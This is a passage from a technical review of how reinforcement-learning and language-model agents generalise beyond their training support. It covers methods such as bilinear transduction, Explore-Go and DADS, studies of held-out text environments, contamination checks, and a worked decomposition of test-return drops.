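If the average squared error in training, $R_{\text{train}}$, is at most $\sigma^2/4\kappa$, then

$$R_{\text{test}}\;\le\;R_{\text{train}}\;\kappa^2\left(1+64\,\frac{M^4}{\sigma^4}\right)$$

where $M$ is a limit on the size of the true outputs. The guarantee is loose. By its definition $\kappa$ cannot be less than 3, so the limit on the test error is always at least nine times the training error. If $M=\sigma$, it is 585 times the training error.

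Nobody can confirm the second assumption from the training range alone, since the function might change form just outside it. An evaluator can look for evidence against the assumption by training on inputs from 20 to 35 and testing on those from 35 to 40. Failure there would be a good reason not to trust the method at 45.

The method also can't reach inputs beyond 60, because the largest training difference is 20. When Netanyahu and colleagues moved test inputs farther and farther away, predictions stayed accurate up to a distance of about the width of the training range, then failed.

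### Robots beyond the range of their demonstrations

Netanyahu and colleagues also tried the method on four simulated robot tasks. The robots learned by copying an expert's demonstrations, so the results don't directly show how agents that learn from reward would behave.

- In Reach and Push, a robot arm had to move to a goal or push an object there. Demonstrations had goals on one side of the table, with a sideways position between 0 and 0.4 for Reach and between 0 and 0.3 for Push. The test goals were on the other side.
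- In Slider, the robot had to strike a ball so that it rolled to a target. The ball's mass was an input to the policy. It was between 60 and 130 in the demonstrations and between 5 and 15 in the test.
- In Adroit, a robot hand with 30 action dimensions had to pick up a ball and carry it to a location outside the demonstrated region.

The table gives the average final error in the test. The "pairs only" column is for a network that received the anchor and the difference but did not have to use products.

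| Task | Expert | Linear model | Ordinary network | Pairs only | Bilinear transduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.007 |
| Push | 0.012 | 0.258 | 0.258 | 0.159 | 0.020 |
| Slider | 0.105 | 0.609 | 0.469 | 0.495 | 0.149 |
| Adroit | 0.035 | 0.337 | 0.331 | 0.409 | 0.147 |

Bilinear transduction came close to the expert on the first three tasks. On Reach, a linear model did equally well, so a simple link between old and new goals was enough. On Push, the linear model's error was more than ten times as large. Rewriting the input was not enough without the products, as the "pairs only" column shows. On Adroit, bilinear transduction beat all the alternatives, but its error was still about four times the expert's.

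All four tests stayed within the distance at which the method can work. The new goals for Reach and Push were at most one training width away. The lightest ball was 55 units below the demonstrated range, which was 70 units wide. The table therefore provides no evidence about goals or masses farther out.

The method also needs inputs with meaningful differences. Differences in position or mass are meaningful, but the pixel-by-pixel difference between two camera images may have little to do with the task. In a separate experiment on where to grasp an object, the researchers first compressed each three-dimensional scan into a few numbers and subtracted those. Designers who already know the right link can build it into the network instead. For example, a convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole image, which helps it recognise a familiar pattern in a new place.

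### More practice in the old levels

The agents that learned to ignore the background colour of the cross-shaped grid had no such formula. They used Explore-Go, a training method that exposes an agent to more of the states it could already reach. Weltevrede and colleagues change the start of each training episode in three steps:

1. Choose a number of steps at random, up to a fixed maximum.
2. Explore for that many steps, ignoring the reward.
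3. Treat the resulting state as the start of the episode, and train the main agent only on what happens from there.

Explore-Go leads the agent to visit more of the reachable states in training, but it doesn't change which states are reachable. It helps directly when the test states are reachable in training, because the agent may have already practised in them. When they are unreachable, it can help only indirectly, by weakening chance correlations that held along the agent's usual routes.

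The main experiment used Four Rooms, with 200 training levels and 200 test levels that were unreachable during training because their doorway layouts were new. Explore-Go improved the average test performance of both DQN and PPO over 20 runs. It also lowered PPO's performance on the training levels, so choosing between PPO with and without Explore-Go by training score would have selected the agent that did worse on the test levels.

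More exploration did not always improve test performance. Weltevrede and colleagues compared Explore-Go with a method called TEE, in which 50 copies of the agent collect data in parallel and explore to different degrees throughout training. TEE covered a larger share of the possible state–action pairs than Explore-Go but did worse in the test. Its estimates of the return from each state were also less accurate.

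This is probably because DQN estimates the value of an action partly from its own estimate for the next state, and exploration often leads to states where those estimates are poor. Training on poor estimates can replace one misleading pattern with another. Explore-Go avoids much of this by leaving the exploratory steps out of the training data, so the agent learns from its own attempts to reach the goal from each new starting point. When the researchers put the exploratory steps back in, both the value estimates and test performance got worse. They describe the trade-off between coverage and accuracy as a hypothesis, since these experiments don't fully isolate the two.

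The comparison used some information from outside the training support, because the researchers chose the learning algorithms' settings based on performance on a separate set of unreachable levels. A developer without such levels would have to choose the settings another way and might get worse results.

Explore-Go also helped in a first-person maze built with ViZDoom, a research platform based on the video game Doom. The goal was in one of four positions in training and one of 14 in the test, so test levels with a new goal position were unreachable. Agents with and without Explore-Go did about equally well in training, but those with it did significantly better in the test.

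Explore-Go helped less on two simulated control tasks. It gave at most a slight advantage when the agent received the positions and speeds of the moving parts as numbers. When the agent received images, Explore-Go clearly helped on one of the two tasks. This fits the explanation, because images contain more irrelevant details that can coincide with the right action.

An earlier paper by Weltevrede and colleagues tested Explore-Go on the 16 Procgen games, with 200 training levels per game and five runs. Explore-Go did not differ significantly from ordinary PPO in 11 games, and appeared better in three and slightly worse in two. In the three games where it seemed to help, other objects move on their own, so the situation changes a lot even if the player hardly moves. Weltevrede and colleagues suspect that in many of the other games, the exploring agent did not reach usefully different states.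 If so, Explore-Go mainly took up steps that PPO could have used for learning.

### Adding data from the test environment

Developers can also widen the training support with a small amount of data from the target environment, where they plan to use the agent. In *Policy Learning for Off-Dynamics RL with Deficient Support*, Le Pham Van, Tran and Gupta (2024) study agents that train mostly in a simulator but occasionally act in the target environment. They call the simulator's support *deficient* if some transition is possible in the target environment but impossible in the simulator.

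They derive a limit on how much a policy's performance can differ between the two environments. One part of it concerns the missing transitions:

$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\int_{\text{missing }s'}P_{\text{target}}(s'\mid s,a)\;\left|V_{\text{sim}}(s')\right|ds'\right]$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the average is over the states and actions the policy encounters in the target, and $V_{\text{sim}}(s')$ is the policy's expected return from state $s'$ in the simulator. This part is small if missing transitions are rare or if they lead to states with values near zero, such as fail states.

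The other part of the limit, which covers transitions that both environments allow, contains an error as printed. It adds up the differences between the two probability densities before taking the absolute value, so positive and negative differences can cancel. If both environments allowed the same single range of next states, the limit would be zero however different the probabilities within that range were. It also leaves out transitions that only the simulator allows.

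A missing transition can still lead to a familiar state. A gust of wind might carry a robot to a place it has visited many times, but in a way the simulator doesn't allow. The robot may know what to do after it arrives, even though its training did not prepare it for the gust. Missing transitions are more dangerous when they lead to states the agent can't reach any other way.

The method, called DADS, changes the simulator data in three ways:

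1. It samples simulator transitions more often if they are typical of the target. The weight is the density ratio raised to the power $1/(1+\mu)$. With $\mu=1$, a transition that is nine times as likely in the target gets a weight of 3.
2. It blends simulator transitions with target transitions. Each blend is $\lambda x_{\text{sim}}+(1-\lambda)x_{\text{target}}$, where $x$ contains the state, action, reward and next state, and $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1.
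3. It adjusts the rewards to discourage the agent from relying on transitions that are more common in the modified data than in the target.

The first step is a form of importance weighting, so it cannot produce anything the simulator lacks. Only the blending widens the support. About two thirds of the blends have $\lambda$ below 0.1 or above 0.9, which keeps them close to one of the originals. Some blends describe impossible events. For example, averaging a state in which a robot's foot touches the ground with one in which it doesn't would give half a contact. Le Pham Van and colleagues acknowledge this risk and, before blending, use the first step to discard simulator transitions that are unlikely in the target.

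The researchers tested DADS on four simulated robots: Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker. After each move, they added random noise to the robot's next state. The noise ranges for the simulator and the target overlapped only partly, and the researchers made the overlap large, medium or small. This gave 12 settings, with five runs in each.

Agents trained only in the simulator did considerably worse in the target environment than agents trained there, on every task. When the overlap was large, the methods that used both simulator and target data gave fairly similar results. As the overlap shrank, plain importance weighting and a method that only adjusted the rewards did much worse. DADS did better than both on most tasks. In the Walker experiments, removing either the weighting or the blending lowered the return, and removing the blending did the most harm when the overlap was medium or small.

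A simpler remedy is to train in the simulator and then continue training on the limited target data. DADS beat this *fine-tuning* in nine of the 12 settings. In the other three, all with HalfCheetah, fine-tuning matched DADS at large and medium overlap and beat it at small overlap. Le Pham Van and colleagues suggest that HalfCheetah is easier to adapt because its episodes don't end when the robot makes a mistake. An agent that can continue after an error has more chance to use what it already knows.

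In six of the 12 settings, DADS also beat agents trained only on target data, although the paper calls them an "oracle". Those agents had limited target data, so their scores are not an upper limit on possible performance.

These results don't show how an agent would cope with a support shift it had no data about, since DADS collects target data throughout training. The method may also miss new states that matter. If the agent never reaches a dangerous state during its few episodes in the target environment, DADS has no data from that state to blend. Developers who can edit levels or choose starting states can add such states without waiting for the agent to reach them, but they need to know which ones to add.

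## Language-model agents whose training support is unknown

Most of the agents described so far began as untrained networks, so all their experience came from environments that their developers chose. Many newer agents begin as language models, which have already been trained to predict text in an enormous collection of web pages, books and code, a stage called *pretraining*. Developers then give the model tools, such as a search engine, and use reinforcement learning to improve how it uses them. The agent acts by writing text and receives text back from the environment.

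An evaluator of a language-model agent may have a list of its reinforcement-learning environments but usually can't inspect its pretraining text. An environment missing from the list may still be well represented in that text, for example in tutorials, source code or transcripts of earlier experiments.

### Three kinds of training support

Suppose the five-cell grid becomes a text game, and no reinforcement-learning episode starts in the Annex. Whether the Annex was within the training support then depends on which support the evaluator means:

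- *Pretraining support* is what the pretraining text could contain. It may include the Annex if someone posted a walkthrough online.
- *Reinforcement-learning support* is what could come up in reinforcement-learning episodes. It excludes the Annex.
- The *starting policy's support* is what the model could write before reinforcement learning began. If the evaluator puts that model in the Annex and it sometimes types the command to leave, then leaving is within this support.

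Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that a language model gives positive probability to every finite text its generation rules permit, so the starting policy's support, taken strictly, includes almost everything. They therefore count a question as accessible only if the model's chance of solving it exceeds some threshold. In practice, they check whether at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds, which can miss rare successes.

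Whole episodes can be far less probable than their individual steps suggest. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, studied command-line agents. Under the starting model, the trained agent's actions were only slightly less likely than the starting model's own, with an average negative log-likelihood of 12.2 against 10.3. But the trained agent's successful episodes were about $e^{228}$, or $10^{99}$, times as probable under the trained policy as under the starting one. The second figure also covers the agent's written reasoning, so the two are not directly comparable. Still, the overlap is far too thin for reweighting the starting model's episodes by trajectory ratios to work.

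In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) separated pretraining support from reinforcement-learning support by training small models from scratch. The models solved arithmetic problems set in different stories, such as a zoo or a school story. Pretraining included problems of up to 20 operations in one story but only two-operation problems in a second. Half of the reinforcement-learning data then used the second story, with up to 20 operations.

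When the second story made up none or 0.1% of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning failed to teach the models to solve problems in it, even with 128 attempts per problem. When it made up 1%, reinforcement learning helped on the hardest problems. The second story was within the reinforcement-learning support in every case, so being in that support was not sufficient. The models had only 100 million parameters and did not use tools, so the 1% threshold may not apply to larger agents or to agents that use tools.

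### Training in one environment, testing in four others

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained two language models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and the larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained each model separately in five text environments, then tested every resulting agent in all five:

- WebShop, a simulated online shop;
- SearchQA, where the agent answers questions with the help of a search engine;
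- TextCraft, a crafting game based on Minecraft;
- ALFWorld, a set of household chores;
- BabyAI, a gridworld.

The table gives the larger model's average score out of 100, over eight attempts per task. Scores in the agent's own training environment are in bold.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
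| WebShop | **86.5** | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | **46.1** | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | **80.9** | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | **92.0** | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | **88.8** |

Training raised the larger model's scores by an average of 41.5 points in the training environment and 3.4 points in other environments. The smaller model's average gains were 50.7 and 3.3 points. In the other environments, 15 of the larger model's 20 scores rose and five fell, while 13 of the smaller model's scores rose and seven fell.

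The largest rise, from 28.6 to 47.1, was in WebShop after training in SearchQA. The starting model tended to paste the whole shopping instruction into the search bar, but the SearchQA agent had learned to search for the key details.

The largest fall was also in WebShop, where the score dropped from 28.6 to 10.3 after training in BabyAI. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues believe the agent came to depend on the list. This can't be the whole explanation, because the smaller model also trained with the list and its WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4.

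Agents handled new tasks in a familiar environment much better. Training the larger model only on easy WebShop tasks raised its score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5. Training in a second environment also did little harm to performance in the first. An agent trained in WebShop and then TextCraft scored 82.5 in TextCraft and still scored 86.3 in WebShop. But training a TextCraft agent further in BabyAI cut its score in WebShop, which neither stage included, from 38.3 to 23.0.

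### Which training environments preserved performance elsewhere

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) studied which properties of a training environment help an agent keep its abilities in other environments. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and four environments: ALFWorld, WebShop, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory.

The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so it would have had little performance to lose there. Liu and colleagues therefore prepared two starting models. V1 had 20 steps of reinforcement learning in WebShop. V2 learned to imitate expert demonstrations from SciWorld and some of V1's episodes from ALFWorld and WebShop. V1's performance in SciWorld stayed near zero even after extensive reinforcement learning, while V2's rose from 18.0% to 38.2%. SciWorld was within the reinforcement-learning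 support in both cases, but V1 succeeded so rarely that training had almost nothing to reward.

Each agent then trained for 150 steps in one environment. The table gives success rates in percent. Where there are two figures, the second is for training with *state randomisation*, which adds irrelevant text to what the agent reads. In ALFWorld, the added text might be a sentence about an unrelated dirty bowl. Liu and colleagues added such text to about half of the training episodes.

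| Start | Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | No further training | 25.8 | 34.4 | 12.5 | 3.1 |
| V1 | ALFWorld | **73.0 / 73.5** | 15.2 / 23.8 | 14.0 / 11.2 | – |
| V1 | WebShop | 10.8 / 17.8 | **58.0 / 62.0** | 12.8 / 11.0 | – |
| V1 | Sokoban | 20.5 / 21.2 | 15.0 / 24.8 | **48.5 / 49.2** | – |
| V2 | No further training | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
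| V2 | ALFWorld | **82.5 / 78.5** | 30.5 / 30.3 | 9.8 / 11.0 | 10.0 / 12.5 |
| V2 | WebShop | 17.0 / 25.8 | **67.0 / 66.0** | 9.0 / 11.8 | 13.8 / 15.5 |
| V2 | Sokoban | 20.0 / 20.8 | 34.0 / 37.0 | **49.8 / 51.5** | 13.0 / 13.0 |
| V2 | SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | **38.2** |

Without randomisation, success rates in other environments fell in 16 of 18 cases and rose very slightly in the other two, both in Sokoban. Randomisation improved 11 of the 15 results it could affect, but the agent did better than its starting model in only one of them, so randomisation mostly reduced the damage from training.

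Sokoban is the only environment absent from the preparation of both V1 and V2. Randomisation changed Sokoban scores by one to three points, lowering both scores for agents that started from V1 and raising both for agents that started from V2. Three of the four largest improvements were in environments where the starting model had already trained, through practice or imitation. There is therefore stronger evidence that randomisation protects recently learned skills than that it helps in unfamiliar environments.

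Liu and colleagues conclude that agents keep their other abilities better when the training environment gives them more information to read and requires longer plans. V2 did best elsewhere after training in SciWorld, followed by Sokoban, WebShop and ALFWorld. ALFWorld also had the shortest descriptions, averaging 1,572 characters, compared with about 2,850 to 3,100 in the others. Realism did not explain the ranking, since Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, ranked above ALFWorld's household chores.

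The measure of planning is less convincing. It is V2's average number of steps, with every failure counted as the maximum of 50. The four environments rank in the same order by this average as by V2's failure rate, so the measure may reflect how poorly V2 did in an environment more than how much planning that environment requires. Liu and colleagues themselves call the evidence from four environments indicative.

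After training in ALFWorld, agents that began as V2 succeeded in 30.5% of WebShop tasks if they wrote out step-by-step reasoning before acting, and in 1.0% if they did not. The second group went without reasoning in both training and testing, so the result doesn't show at which stage reasoning helped.

### "Held-out" names a split, not a support relation

Both studies measure performance in environments left out of one stage of training. Researchers often call these *held-out environments*, but the agent may have encountered similar ones before.

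A WebShop page is certainly new text relative to reinforcement learning in BabyAI. At a coarser resolution it may not be new, because searching and choosing from a list may be familiar from elsewhere. Whether it is new relative to pretraining is unknown. Most of these environments date from 2022 or earlier and the models from 2024, so the pretraining text could have included the environments' code or descriptions. The starting models also had non-zero scores, so they could already produce some successful episodes.

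Missing experience alone can't explain the falls in performance. The larger Qwen model scored 28.6 in WebShop before it was trained in BabyAI, although it had no reinforcement-learning experience of WebShop then either. Its score fell because training changed the policy. The smaller model's score rose after training in BabyAI, so the relation between the two environments doesn't determine even whether the score rises or falls.

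Earlier training can also change the effect. After the same WebShop training, Sokoban performance hardly changed for agents that began as V1 but fell from 14.1% to 9.0% for those that began as V2. *MidTool* (2026) compared models with and without extra training on synthetic tool-use data before reinforcement learning. The two groups reached similar rewards late in reinforcement learning, but the models with the extra training still did better on other benchmarks.

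Two environments with the same name may differ. Liu and colleagues used a version of ALFWorld that listed the valid actions, while Xi and colleagues used one that did not. Training on the first version lowered performance on WebShop, and training on the second raised it. The studies also differed in their models, how they prepared them and how they scored performance, so the list of actions may not explain the opposite results.

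These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning in one environment can help or harm performance in another. They do not show how an agent would handle something that no stage of its training could have contained.

### Looking for traces of pretraining

When developers publish their training data, an evaluator can search it. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, did this for Olmo 3, a language model with open data. They searched all the later training data, but only 1% of the pretraining data, for items that pose the same problem as a benchmark question in different words. They found these duplicates for every problem in MBPP, a set of programming exercises, and for 76% of those in CodeForces, a set of competition problems. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

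In the same study, models trained on reworded versions of half of a reasoning benchmark scored about 20 points higher on both halves, but not on a related benchmark. Contamination may therefore still raise scores on new questions written in the style of an old benchmark. The study covers code and logic problems. An agent environment would probably be harder to search for in training data because its rules may be scattered across code, papers and transcripts.

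An evaluator who lacks the training data can remove the agent's tools and see which questions it still answers correctly. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) did this with BrowseComp, a set of difficult questions meant to require web searches. One model answered 44.5% of them correctly without searching, given four attempts at each. The paper then introduced 335 questions that depended on obscure facts from the previous 90 days. Every model tested without tools scored below 2% on these.

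With search, the 11 models scored 14 to 36 points lower on the new questions than on BrowseComp. People solved about the same share of both sets, 31% and 30%, so the new questions are unlikely to be harder in general. The test detects useful knowledge, but a model can know an answer without having seen the question. It also can't detect whether pretraining taught the model how to search.

Asking a model about an environment provides weaker evidence of whether it encountered that environment in training. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) asked twelve models to describe two games and told them not to invent rules. One model gave specific action names from the game Cleanup but got the duration of one action's effect wrong. A detailed correct answer suggests earlier exposure, but a model may have seen the environment and still answer incorrectly or not at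 all.

### Substitutes for a support check

An evaluator who can't establish the pretraining support can still test narrower claims.

#### Rules invented after the training cutoff

The evaluator can build a synthetic environment whose rules were created after the model's training data ended. For example, a text game could assign a random effect to each of six invented substances. The model can't have read the assignments, so any success above chance must come from information in the game. The evaluator can also use some assignments in reinforcement learning and hold out others for the test, so that the reinforcement-learning support is known exactly.

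This isolates the ability to use new rules, but the format may still be familiar. *EMemBench* (2026), which generates questions from an agent's own progress through a game, notes that models could have memorised the templates. The cutoff also has to cover every update to the model after pretraining.

#### The untrained starting model

Comparing the trained agent with its starting model on the same test isolates what reinforcement learning changed, because both have the same pretraining. The comparison does not remove the influence of pretraining, since reinforcement learning may have strengthened something the model had already read about.

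The evaluator should give the starting model and the trained agent many attempts and count losses as well as gains. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, gave a search agent 64 attempts at each question, with up to five searches per attempt. On 100 questions where the second search depends on the result of the first, the trained agent solved five that the starting model never solved, and never solved one that the starting model did.

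This is weak evidence for the new capability that Zhai and colleagues infer from it. If gains and losses were equally likely, six changes would split at least this unevenly 22% of the time. On the control problems, which were mathematics without tools, the trained agent gained three and lost three. No successes in 64 attempts is also compatible with a success rate of up to 4.6%, so a newly solved question may already have been within the starting policy's support.

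Wu and colleagues used at least 1,024 attempts per question in their main comparisons, on reasoning tasks without this kind of tool use. One trained model gained 48 questions and lost 175. Zhu and colleagues found that trained agents' advantage shrank, and sometimes reversed, when the agents had few turns, so a comparison at a single turn limit can mislead.

#### Controlled changes to the test

The evaluator can also change one part of a familiar environment and leave the rest alone. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends altering tasks so that memorised solutions no longer work, and treating scores on public benchmarks as upper bounds. For an agent, three changes are especially useful:

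- **Tool names.** Give the search tool an invented name and explain what it does. This isolates reliance on the familiar name.
- **Interface.** Remove the list of valid actions or change the format of the replies. This isolates reliance on how the environment presents information, and removing the list in BabyAI would test Xi and colleagues' explanation directly.
- **Goal.** Keep the shop and its tools, but ask for the cheapest item of a certain type instead of the best match. This isolates whether the agent follows the new instruction or keeps pursuing the goal that training rewarded.

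Evaluators should run both the trained agent and its starting model on each version. If an invented tool name lowers the starting model's score by 5 points and the trained agent's by 30, the change itself made the task somewhat harder, and the other 25 points reflect a reliance on the original name that reinforcement learning added. The comparison fails if the starting model scores close to zero, because its score can barely fall.

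## Running a controlled test and attributing the drop

An evaluator who can choose the levels can build test sets that change one thing at a time and run the same frozen agent on each. The results show how much of a drop in return comes from changed frequencies and how much from situations missing from training.

### Four test sets

Suppose an environment has three types of level. In training, 95% of levels are type A, 5% are type B and none are type C. The trained agent's average return is 0.9 in type A, 0.3 in type B and 0.1 in type C. Where the developers plan to use the agent, the shares will be 40%, 40% and 20%. The evaluator runs it on four sets:

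| Test set | Type A | Type B | Type C | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 95% | 5% | 0% | 0.87 |
| Reweighted | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.60 |
| New type added | 76% | 4% | 20% | 0.72 |
| Combined | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.50 |

The baseline set uses fresh levels in the training proportions, so memorising levels can't inflate its score. A fresh type A level counts as familiar because the evaluator judges support by type. The reweighted set has a density shift. The third set has a support shift but keeps A and B in their training ratio of 19 to 1, and the combined set has both shifts.

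Running a few hundred levels of each type is best, because the mean return for any mixture is then a weighted average of the means for each type. Running the combined set as well checks this calculation. If its mean differs from 0.50 by more than chance would explain, something other than the level's type affects the return. For example, an agent that remembers earlier episodes may do worse in type A just after a type C level.

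This design requires control over what makes a level type C. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that when researchers can set only the random seed, they will struggle to confirm that a test level contains anything new. It recommends environments such as MiniHack, where they can specify the important parts of a level and let the generator fill in the rest.

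Chan, Lampinen and colleagues (2022) built reweighted test sets in *Zipfian environments for Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents follow instructions about 50 objects in a simulated playroom, and a few of the objects are far more common in training than the rest. One agent scored almost perfectly when objects appeared at their training frequencies, but it responded correctly to the ten rarest objects less than 60% of the time.

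Two details of that study are useful for designing other tests. One task was to put an object into a box, and the agent practised the full task only with the ten most common objects. Testing it with rare objects changes how often each object appears, but it is a support shift in combinations of object and task. In a separate set of 30 tasks, Chan and colleagues trained some agents with the task frequencies in one order and others with the order reversed. Comparing the two groups helps separate the effect of a task's rarity from the effect of its difficulty.

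### Raising a share from zero

The evaluator can also train several groups of agents that differ in how often type C appears in training, for example in 0, 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10% of levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels in this way. Type C levels should replace type A levels, so that type B stays at 5%, and every group should train on the same number of levels.

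The plot should show the return in type C alone against the share on a logarithmic scale, with zero marked separately. If the return stays near 0.1 up to a share of 0.1% and then climbs, a share below 0.1% is about as bad as none for an agent with this training budget.

The curve will not show where the support changes. With 100,000 training levels, a share of 0.001% leaves 37% of agents with no type C levels, the same as the zero group, so it is worth recording how many type C levels each agent encountered as well as the share its developers chose.

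### Unseen does not mean far away

A type that never appeared in training may still be very similar to types that did. Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a chessboard. Suppose an agent trains with goals only on black squares and is then tested with a goal on a white one. The white square lies between black squares the agent has learned to reach, so the agent may get there by combining what it knows. Success would be weak evidence that it could reach a goal far outside the board.

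Moeini and colleagues wanted a harder test for agents that adapt to a new task using their record of earlier episodes. They placed goals and obstacles in a nine-by-nine grid, mostly near the centre in training and mostly near the edge in the test. The probability of a cell at distance $d$ from the centre is proportional to $e^{-\alpha d}$ in training and $e^{\alpha d}$ in the test. They prove that the two distributions separate completely as $\alpha$ tends to infinity, but their experiments used $\alpha = 0.5$. At that value, every cell has a positive probability in training, so the test is a density shift.

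The severity of the shift depends on whether the formula uses distance or squared distance, which the paper leaves unclear. With the formula above, a goal in a given corner is roughly ten times as likely in the test as in training. With the squared distance, which the paper's proof uses, it would be about 13 million times as likely. A whole map shifts further than a single goal under either formula because it also has 25 obstacles.

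The chessboard test uses new types that are close to the training types, while the edge test uses types that were possible in training but far from typical. To separate the effects of novelty and distance, an evaluator should include new types at several distances from the training types. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with two parameters. In training, either friction varies between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, or gravity varies over that range while friction stays at 1. A level with both at 0.5 is a new combination of familiar values, whereas a friction of 0.2 is outside the training range. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) includes an intermediate set, in which one parameter is inside its training range and the other is outside.

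Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained teams of agents on recorded data from four environments, tested them on tasks missing from the data, and measured how far each test task was from the nearest training task. They calculated this distance from two numbers that describe each task, such as the number of shelves and the number of robots in a warehouse, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. If teams range from 2 to 32 robots, a warehouse with 17 robots is 0.5 away from one with 2 robots and the same number of shelves.

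They also prove a bound on the regret in a test task $z$:

$$\text{regret}(z)\;\le\;\varepsilon+2L\,\min_i d(z_i,z)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits the regret in every training task $z_i$, and $L$ limits how quickly any policy's return can change with distance. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.05 and $L$ is 1, the regret at a distance of 0.1 is at most 0.25. The distance $d$ in the theorem compares the rewards and transition probabilities of two tasks. Hidaoui and colleagues could not compute it, so the pairs of numbers stand in for it.

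Training on many tasks gave about 3.2 times the test return of training on one, averaged over the four environments. More recordings of the same warehouse tasks hardly helped on new tasks. The training tasks also covered the test tasks better as more were added, but this was inevitable, because adding a training task can never increase the distance from a test task to its nearest training task. The experiment is therefore better evidence for varied training than for this measure of distance. The two numbers also leave out the layout of the shelves, so the distance between two quite different warehouses can be zero.

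A short distance is most misleading when a small change reverses what the agent should do. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* tests agents in environments where a hidden setting inverts the effect of their actions. Two levels with the same pole length and gravity can therefore require opposite actions. Hidaoui and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption about $L$ may fail when tasks change abruptly.

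### Splitting the drop

The agent's mean return falls from 0.87 to 0.50, a drop of 0.37. If only the balance between A and B had changed, the expected mean would be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60, so that change accounts for 0.27 of the drop. Giving 20% of the test to type C lowers the mean from 0.60 to 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50, so the new type accounts for the other 0.10.

The return within a familiar type can change as well, which requires a third term. Let $p_k$ and $q_k$ be the shares of type $k$ in training and in the test, and let $g_k$ and $g'_k$ be the agent's average returns under training and test conditions. Let $F$ be the set of familiar types and $m$ their total share of the test. The split uses four averages:

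$$M_0=\sum_{k\in F}p_k g_k\qquad M_1=\sum_{k\in F}\frac{q_k}{m}\,g_k\qquad M_2=\sum_{k\in F}\frac{q_k}{m}\,g'_k\qquad M_3=\sum_k q_k g'_k$$

The drop is then

$$M_0-M_3=\underbrace{(M_0-M_1)}_{\text{frequencies}}+\underbrace{(M_1-M_2)}_{\text{within types}}+\underbrace{(M_2-M_3)}_{\text{new types}}$$

Suppose the agent's return in type A is only 0.8 under test conditions. The four averages are then 0.87, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.46. Of the total drop of 0.41, 0.27 comes from the change in frequencies, 0.05 from the change within type A and 0.09 from type C.

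Economists have long used similar splits to study differences in average wages. *Detailed Gender Wage Gap Decompositions* (2024) adds separate terms for workers who have no counterpart of the other sex, such as male professional footballers. Type C also lacks a counterpart, because it has no training return to compare with its test return.

### What return is attainable

Type C may be hard for any agent, so the split does not measure regret. The evaluator can estimate the attainable return by training a control agent, called a *specialist*, on type C with the same network and a large training budget.

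If the specialist gets only 0.15 in type C, matching it would raise the test mean by 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, even though the split assigns 0.10 to the new type. If the specialist gets 0.85, matching it would raise the mean by 0.15, which is more than the split assigns. The numbers differ because the split compares the agent's return in type C with its own average of 0.60 in familiar types, not with the best possible return in type C.

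Type B needs the same control. If a specialist scores 0.9 on type B, matching that score would raise the test mean by 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. If the specialist scores 0.3, type B is probably just hard, and the agent's lack of practice did no measurable harm.

A specialist may not have found the best policy, as in Bono and colleagues' noisy games, so its return is only a lower limit on what is possible. For each type, the evaluator should therefore use the highest return that any agent reached. Training one agent on the full test mixture is also worthwhile, because two specialists can each do well even if no single agent of that size can learn both types.

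Hidaoui and colleagues built this kind of control into their scores by dividing each team's return by that of a team trained directly on the same task. In the new warehouse tasks, the best method reached 62% of the directly trained team's return. This score is more informative than a raw return, which would be low in any difficult warehouse.

### How many agents and how many levels

Two agents trained in the same way can differ a good deal, because a random seed determines their starting weights and the levels they encounter. *CRAX* (2026), a set of robot benchmarks, includes results for each method trained with 20 seeds in eight environments. The half-width of the 95% confidence interval was about 90% of the mean score with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. In two environments the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to have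 similar scores.

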